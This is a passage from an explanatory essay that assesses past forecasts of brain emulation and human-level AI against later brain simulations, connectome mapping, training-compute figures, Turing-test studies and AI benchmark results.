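In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more measured case in *Technology Review*. Allen had founded an institute for brain science in 2003, so he had been funding the kind of data Kurzweil was counting on. According to AI Impacts, they argued that human-level software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045.

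They were pessimistic about understanding the brain because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more". If so, the amount of data can double every year while the fraction of the problem solved hardly changes.

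In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. He then returned to the genome, arguing that it holds far too little information for evolution to have shaped every structure in the brain separately, as he took Allen and Greaves to claim.

This answers the claim that every circuit has its own inherited design. It doesn't answer the brake argument, which is about how much effort discovery takes, not how much there is to discover. Myers had asked for a measure of how much neuroscientists know, how much they need to know and how fast the gap is closing. That would have settled the matter, but neither Kurzweil nor his critics supplied it. The closest substitute is the record of what modellers have built and what anatomists have mapped.

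### Simulations of ever more neurons

The first simulation with as many neurons as a human brain finished in the year Kurzweil's book came out. According to Eugene Izhikevich's account, reproduced in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, his model had 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, arranged like the cortex and the thalamus, the relay station beneath it. The model produced rhythms like those in recordings from real brains. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors. According to *Large brain simulations*, from the institute where he worked, he had removed plasticity, the ability of synapses to change, to reach that size, so the model could not learn.

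His run gives a rough check on the estimates of the brain's speed. Twenty-seven processors running at 3 billion cycles per second complete about 3.5 × 10^17 cycles in 50 days. To keep up with a living brain, a machine would have to complete that many every second. That is 35 times Kurzweil's functional figure, even though the model did nothing useful.

Henry Markram chose detail over size when he started the Blue Brain project in Lausanne with IBM in 2005. He was known among neuroscientists for experiments on how the timing of pulses changes a synapse, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Computerwoche's *Blue brain power* reported that the supercomputer arrived in July and simulated 25,000 simple neurons in August, with 10,000 complex neurons to follow. An IBM researcher said at the time that even a model of many cortical columns would be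 far from a model of a brain.

In 2009 Markram said that a human brain could be running in a computer within ten years. In 2015 his team published its main result, a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses from a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex. Each neuron had realistic branches and electrical channels, but the team had no wiring diagram of the tissue, so it used statistical rules to place the connections. Markram's project, Blue Brain, closed at the end of 2024.

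IBM's own group in California focused on scale. In 2007 it simulated 8 million simple neurons, about half the number in a mouse's cortex, and in 2009 it announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) describes that machine as having 147,456 processors with a gigabyte of memory each. The simulation's billion neurons are about 1 per cent of the number in the whole brain, so the 4.5 per cent must refer to the cortex.

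The cat simulation won a major computing prize and drew a furious response within days. Markram wrote to IBM that the claim was a hoax. The simulated neurons were points without branches or realistic channels, and in his view the result was not close even to an ant's brain. *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (IEEE Spectrum, 2009) explains that the quarrel called the legitimacy of brain simulation in general into question.

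He was right that having as many neurons as a cat does not make a program anything like a cat. Nobody tested whether the program could do anything a cat does. But his objection assumed that the missing biology matters for what a brain can do, and he had no experiment to show that.

The table gives the main runs up to 2013, with one from 2025 for comparison.

| Year | Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail of each neuron | Computing time for one second of activity |
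|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Izhikevich, human size | 10^11 | 10^15 | Simple, no learning | 50 days |
| 2007 | IBM, mouse scale | 8 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^10 | Simple | 10 seconds |
| 2009 | IBM, cat scale | 1.6 × 10^9 | 8.9 × 10^12 | Simple | About 11 minutes |
| 2012 | IBM, human scale | 5.3 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^14 | Very simple | About 26 minutes |
| 2013 | K computer | 1.7 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^13 | Simple | 40 minutes |
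| 2025 | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^10 | Branches and channels | About half a minute |

The time for the cat-scale run assumes that each neuron fires once per second on average, and more activity takes proportionally longer. The 2012 run had five times as many neurons as a human brain. Leitl (2012), in *kurzweilai*, forwarded the news to a mailing list under the heading "human-scale neural network simulation", but IBM stressed that it had not built a realistic simulation of a brain, and the units in the run were designs for a future chip.

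The K computer run is the most widely quoted. Futurism's *For One Second, a Supercomputer Mimicked the Human Brain* gives 1.73 billion neurons, 10.4 trillion synapses and 40 minutes of computing for one second of activity. DV Hardware adds that the job used 82,944 processors and about a petabyte of memory. These figures match the researchers' own, but Futurism's headline overstates the result, because the network had about 2 per cent of a human brain's neurons, which the team had connected at random. The purpose was to test the software. Gizmodo's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity* put the machine's speed at 10^16 billion operations per second, which is a billion times too high.

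The correct speed, 10^16, matches Kurzweil's figure for a whole brain. Yet a machine that fast was 2,400 times too slow to simulate a fiftieth of a brain's neurons in real time, even in their simplest form. At the same efficiency, simulating a full-size network in real time would need a computer about 120,000 times as fast. This shows how much Kurzweil was relying on someone finding better methods. It doesn't refute his estimate, because he never meant that programmers would simulate neurons one by one.

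### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 Markram's ambitions grew into the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme funded largely by the European Union. *Human Brain Project*, a participant's note from Middlesex University written early in the third year, describes one idea of the project as a complete simulation of a human brain at the level of neurons, but gives the "more accurate aim" as building infrastructure for neuroscience.

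In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's narrow focus and its management, and the following year its board dissolved the small executive committee that Markram led. The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It did not produce a simulated human brain, but it left brain atlases, simulation software and shared computing services that researchers still use.

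The University of Manchester, one of its partners, had explained the difficulty. *A real-time simulation of the human brain* multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 inputs and a few tens of pulses per second to get about 10^16 connections to process each second. That would be a formidable computing challenge if researchers knew how each neuron behaves and how it is connected, but, the paper says, "we don't even know that much."

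Size alone is no longer an obstacle. In 2024 a team in Shanghai published a simulation with 86 billion neurons, the usual modern count for a human brain, run on about 14,000 graphics processors. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, whereas a real neuron has thousands. The team adjusted the simulation until its overall activity resembled a person's fMRI scans. Many different networks could match the scans that well, because each point in a scan averages the activity of a huge number of cells.

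The 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex, by the Allen Institute and Japanese partners, has about as many neurons as IBM's 2007 run and took only somewhat longer per simulated second. It shows that the computing power gained over two decades can go into modeling each neuron's branches and electrical channels.

### Wiring diagrams from worm to mouse

A connectome is a map of all the connections between the neurons in a brain or part of one. Biologists published the first in 1986, for a roundworm with 302 neurons. The next connectome of an adult animal's complete brain came in October 2024, when the FlyWire consortium published a fruit fly's, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells through the microscope images, and correcting its mistakes took an estimated 33 person-years of work.

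Connectomes grew from the worm's 302 neurons to the fly's 139,255 in 38 years, which is nearly nine doublings, or one every 4.3 years. Reaching the human brain would take another 19 doublings. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, a human connectome would arrive in about 2043, and at the rate from worm to fly, in about 2107. The slower rate is based on only two data points, and most of the progress came after 2015, so 2107 is probably too late. However, correcting a map of a human brain with the fly team's methods would take about 20 million years of work, so nearly all of that work would have to be automated.

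In the dispute about complexity, the fly map favors Allen and Greaves, at least for a small brain. Its annotators sorted the neurons into more than 8,000 types, or about 16 neurons per type. That is much more varied than a module of four cell types repeated billions of times, though the parts of the fly's brain that process vision do repeat the same circuit hundreds of times.

Kurzweil's claim that models follow data closely has some support. In the same month, a group led by Philip Shiu published a working model of the fly's brain, based on the new map, that runs on a laptop. It treats every neuron as the same simple unit and sets the strength of each connection by the number of synapses. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that real flies need for feeding. They also predicted which other neurons would drive the feeding muscles,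 and confirmed predictions in live flies.

That is the best evidence so far that wiring alone can reveal what a circuit does. The tests covered feeding and grooming, though, where signals travel from the senses to the muscles in a few steps. The model doesn't learn, has no spontaneous activity and omits hunger and other states that change how a fly responds.

The largest comparable map of a mammal's brain covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS project, which published it in April 2025, first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The map contains about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. In 1979 Francis Crick gave the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons as an example of something it was no use asking for.

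The images fill 1.6 petabytes, and people have fully corrected the reconstructions of only a small share of the neurons. A human brain is 1.5 million times as large as the imaged sample. At the same resolution, its images would fill 2.4 million petabytes, which would cost around $38 billion to store on disk at 2024 prices.

### Data, understanding or hardware

The roundworm is the clearest evidence that hardware is not what held the plan back. The wiring of its 302 neurons has been public for forty years. A detailed simulation of them, with 10,000 compartments per neuron, would take about 3.6 × 10^12 operations per second, a third of what a PlayStation 5 is rated for. Nobody has yet built one that reproduces the range of a worm's behavior.

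A wiring diagram lacks much of what a model needs. It shows where two neurons touch but not reliably how strong the connection is, and often not whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. It also leaves out signals that bypass synapses. In 2023 a group at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The results differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on distant cells.

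Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into three tasks: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model that fits both. Recording lags furthest behind. Microscopes can film most of the neurons in a worm or a young zebrafish, but too slowly to catch individual pulses, and no method records nearly as large a share of a mammal's neurons. Their proposal to record and map the same small animals therefore matters more than another record for the number of neurons simulated. Emulating a mammal's brain also faces the hardware limits on memory and data transfer.

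More data would not automatically bring understanding. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran a very close version of Kurzweil's thought experiment about the unfamiliar computer. They used the standard methods of neuroscience to analyse a simulated 1970s microprocessor as it ran three video games, with complete records of all its roughly 3,500 transistors. Disabling transistors one at a time revealed some that were needed for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. This could have misled a neuroscientist into thinking that those transistors were specific to that game. None of the methods revealed how the processor works.

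An engineer with the same probes would have done better, because an engineer already knows what processors are for and what parts to look for. Kurzweil took that knowledge for granted in his comparison.

The main obstacle to copying the brain was a shortage of data, made worse by a lack of understanding, since nobody knew which data a model would need. Hardware limited only the largest and most detailed simulations. Kurzweil was far off in expecting brain research to produce the software of intelligence by the mid-2020s. Progress since 1986 suggests that a working copy of a human brain is more likely to be many decades away than one decade away. The programs that can now hold a conversation were developed by training neural networks on text, with little use of brain scans.

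## What large computers learned to do without copying the brain

Moravec thought programs would improve largely because researchers had faster machines to run them on, and he did not rely on brain research to supply the missing software. But between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, while AI made little progress.

Moravec attributed this to what AI researchers could afford. In the mid-1960s, American defence money gave them access to computers costing $10 million. Funding then fell while the number of research groups grew, so they moved to cheaper machines, and by the late 1980s many were using $10,000 workstations. Each new class of machine cost less but ran no faster, which left AI programs with about 1 MIPS for thirty years. After 1990 the power available to a single program rose, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998.

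Progress resumed as computers became faster. According to Moravec, good programs for reading printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples followed above 100 MIPS. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years.

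Chess programs kept improving during the long stall in the rest of the field. Computer makers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. This comparison is the best evidence Moravec had, but it isn't decisive, because chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, which make it easier to program than vision or translation.

### Learning from data

Machine learning has since confirmed much of Moravec's claim. A neural network starts with random connection strengths. For each training example, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how a small change in each strength would affect the error, and adjusts all the strengths slightly to reduce it. Researchers knew this method in the 1980s but lacked the data and computing power to use it on a large scale.

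In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train a network on 1.2 million photographs. In that year's main image-recognition contest, the network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

Language models later showed how regular the gains from scale could be. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text fell by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in computation, provided that the model and its training data grew as well. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more useful formula:

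error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The formula implied that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. The DeepMind team trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat a model four times its size that had used about the same amount of computation.

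These scaling laws only partly support Moravec. They predict how well a model will guess the next word, but not when it will be able to prove a theorem or run a business. The 2022 result also improved the method without requiring faster hardware. A later change in method, having models work through a problem step by step before answering, may have mattered even more. Its arrival roughly coincided with faster progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test results. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

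### The total that the argument left out

The mid-2000s argument compared speeds and left out training compute, the total number of operations needed to produce the software in the first place. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

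6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI gives the same figure. Running the model takes only two operations per parameter for each token. At the pace of ordinary speech, a little over three tokens per second, that is about 3 × 10^12 operations per second. Training took as many operations as one copy would use to generate text at that pace for more than 400,000 years.

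The model runs at about a thirtieth of the speed Moravec estimated for the brain and less than a three-thousandth of the speed Kurzweil estimated. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 6.5 × 10^12 bits of memory, about two thirds of Kurzweil's functional estimate. Fluent conversation therefore needs much less speed than either man allowed for a whole brain. This doesn't prove that either estimate was too high, because a program that only writes text does far less than a brain.

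Moravec came closest to anticipating training compute. He was right that programs would be trained centrally and then copied, but he greatly underestimated the computing power this would take. He expected manufacturers to train programs on large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy them into every robot. He estimated that a human-like robot would need 10^14 operations per second, so the factory computer would perform 10^17. At that speed, it would take nearly seven years to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 160 years to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025.

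### Training runs and human lifetimes

The number of operations used to train a model can be compared with the number a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 by the age of thirty. The table repeats this calculation for the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's plausible range and compares the results with Epoch AI's training estimates of about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4.

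| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 30 years | GPT-4's training, in 30-year lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in 30-year lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |

By the low and middle estimates for the brain, GPT-4's training had already used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime. By the high estimate it fell short, but Grok 4's did not. The figures for the models are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's from its hardware and training time, and Grok 4's from xAI's public statements, which are often vague. An error of a factor of two or three would matter little, though, because the estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 10,000. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but there may have been larger ones, since companies seldom publish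 the details.

Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. Training compute for leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while computing per dollar has recently grown by about 49 per cent a year. If both rates held over the same years, most of the increase came from higher spending. Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, far more than the $1,000 yardstick. Moravec had doubted that anyone would use very expensive machines for AI, but a company can justify the expense because it trains a model once and then sells its use to millions of people.

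The comparison with a lifetime leaves out several things:

- **Evolution.** A network starts with random connection strengths. A newborn's brain starts with a design that evolution produced over hundreds of millions of years, and none of that search appears in the 10^24.
- **Data.** Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in thirty years. Llama 3.1's training text was more than 50,000 times as long. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, which a count of words misses.
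- **Energy.** A 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 million, as much as 59,000 such brains.
- **Experiments.** Developers try out many methods before the final run, which Epoch AI found to be a small part of the computing they spend on research and development.

More training compute does not guarantee a better model. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 did better at useful tasks such as coding and search. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

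### Cotra's forecast and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this kind of comparison to forecast when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how many operations the training might take, using several biological reference points, or anchors. The smallest was the computation in a human lifetime, about 10^24 operations, and the largest was all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41.

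Cotra put most weight on anchors between these two and only 5 per cent on the lifetime anchor. For the intermediate anchors, she started from a network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much training it would need with the methods of 2020. She then projected chip prices, improvements in algorithms and the largest sum anyone would spend. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

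Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of danger from superhuman AI, attacked the method in 2021. According to *Hans Moravec*, a wiki entry on the dispute, Yudkowsky wrote his reply as a fictional dialogue and accused Cotra of repeating Moravec's mistake from 1988, when Moravec supposedly predicted human-level AI by 2010. The charge is only half fair, because Moravec's 1988 book gave 2010 as the date for a supercomputer with the power of a brain and 2030 as the date for a personal computer with that power.

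Yudkowsky's main objection was that a brain and an AI program use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes from this that a human-level machine will too. A new algorithm could also greatly reduce the computation required, and nobody can predict from chip prices when it will be discovered.

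Defenders of the anchors can treat them as upper limits instead. If researchers find a learning method as good as the brain's, a machine should need no more than a lifetime's worth of operations, and fewer with a better method. This is sound, but it leaves uncertain when researchers will find such a method. With the methods of its time, GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs, even though its training used about twenty times as many operations as Cotra's lifetime anchor. The larger anchors remain untested, because no known training run has come within a factor of a thousand of 10^30 operations.

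### Conversation with a human rival

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known recent version of the Turing test. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the human. A program that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen half the time. GPT-4.5, told to play a shy young person who used internet slang, was chosen 73 per cent of the time. The large Llama 3.1 model, given the same instructions, was chosen 56 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from half.

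Both models did much worse when no one told them what sort of human to act like. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives win rates of 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for Llama. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, won 23 per cent.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes the good objection that a machine should never score above 50 per cent, because a perfect imitation would leave the interrogator guessing. If interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games, they could tell it apart from a person but were usually wrong about which was which. Bergen himself told the university's news service that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

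*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result. The researchers set no time limit, placed the players in separate rooms on a university campus, and barred computer science students from taking part. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. For a human baseline, the team also ran the parlour game that Turing based his test on, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 of those games.

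Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes. Their own data give this little support, since the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. When Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 15-minute games, interrogators identified the model in only 41 per cent of them. This test used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The choice of model and instructions probably matters more than the time limit. Temtsin's team used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and told it to write in formal language. All of these games were much shorter than the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor.

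In October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues extended the comparison beyond chat in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They had 636 people and 37 AI systems do six tasks, including captioning pictures, associating words and predicting where a viewer would look. In more than 72,000 trials, human and AI judges tried to tell which answers came from people. As the title indicates, the gap between people and AI had narrowed but not disappeared.

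### Mathematics, puzzles and long tasks

Imitation tests reward human weaknesses, so tests with right answers measure ability better. FrontierMath is a collection of research-style mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems. Errors had affected 42 per cent of the whole FrontierMath collection.

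There is little data on how well humans do on these problems. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and students four and a half hours for 23 problems, mostly from the easier tiers. The average team solved 19 per cent, while an AI model of the time solved 22 per cent. This shows that machines beat capable people at speed and breadth, but it does not show that they surpass the best mathematician in each field, because specialists given weeks would do far better.

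Mathematicians' use of AI is better evidence of its practical value. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged help from AI, up from 4 per cent in April. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

The ARC-AGI tests are designed around problems that people find easy but that stored knowledge alone cannot solve. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In the organisers' trials, members of the public averaged about 60 per cent, and at least two people solved each puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent in February 2026.

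A month later the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. By late July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information the model has available as it plays. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The higher one comes from using features that OpenAI designed to manage a long record of play. The lower score is the right one for ranking models, but the higher one is the right one for judging whether a computer can do the task at all, because a computer system may use any software that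 helps it. Much of the remaining gap with people therefore came from how the model handled its memory.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

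A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can usually check, so the horizon does not show that the model could replace an employee for two days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology program by itself, a task the researchers believe would take an engineer weeks. This task also had an unusually clear goal, because a working original already existed.

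Results are less impressive when nobody can state the goal so exactly. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

### Whether matching leads to passing everywhere

The argument's fifth premise was that a machine that matches the brain will then pass it. This happened in chess, and long before that in arithmetic. The premise fits general ability less well, because machines passed people at some tasks while remaining far behind at others.

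Moravec had expected something like this. He compared improving computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were the lowlands, chess and theorem proving the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2048. His order has held up fairly well, except that computers became capable of typed conversation, a form of social interaction, earlier than it implied.

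Physical work is the clearest case where people still do better than computers. In a competition at the end of 2025, programs controlled a simulated robot doing 50 household chores, such as tidying a room and preparing food. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, with credit for partly finished chores. Robots have improved in the year since, but none on sale can walk into an unfamiliar home and do the range of chores that most adults can.

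Ability is uneven within office work as well. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten broad mental abilities, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall. It did well in mathematics and general knowledge but got zero for storing new long-term memories. Among newer models, GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics tests in September 2026 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Epoch AI.

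Kurzweil also expected machines to surpass the brain because they can share what they know. Machines can be copied as he and Moravec described. The large Llama 3.1 model's files take up about 810 gigabytes, so a copy fits on an ordinary disk, and it can do whatever the original can. The number of copies that companies can run is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

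Sharing new knowledge is harder than Kurzweil's example of learning French suggests. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, so what one copy works out for a user does not reach the other copies. The developer has to collect such experience and train a new version. Models of different designs cannot simply exchange parameters. Copying a model multiplies the abilities it already has but does not add ones it lacks, such as loading a dishwasher.

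### Disagreement over "human-level"

In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that machines have already matched people in general ability. They pointed out that no person is good at everything, and that nobody denies a person general intelligence for lacking some skill or being unable to move. They concluded that, by the same standard, current language models have general intelligence.

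In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's claims, disputed that GPT-6 Astra is an artificial general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which published Astra's score of 99.9 per cent, said it was not claiming to have found general intelligence.

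LeCun's objection is partly a forecast about a method, so later systems could prove it wrong. Much of the remaining dispute is about which standard to apply. Chen and his colleagues compare a model with an individual, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to outdo a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which no human could do.
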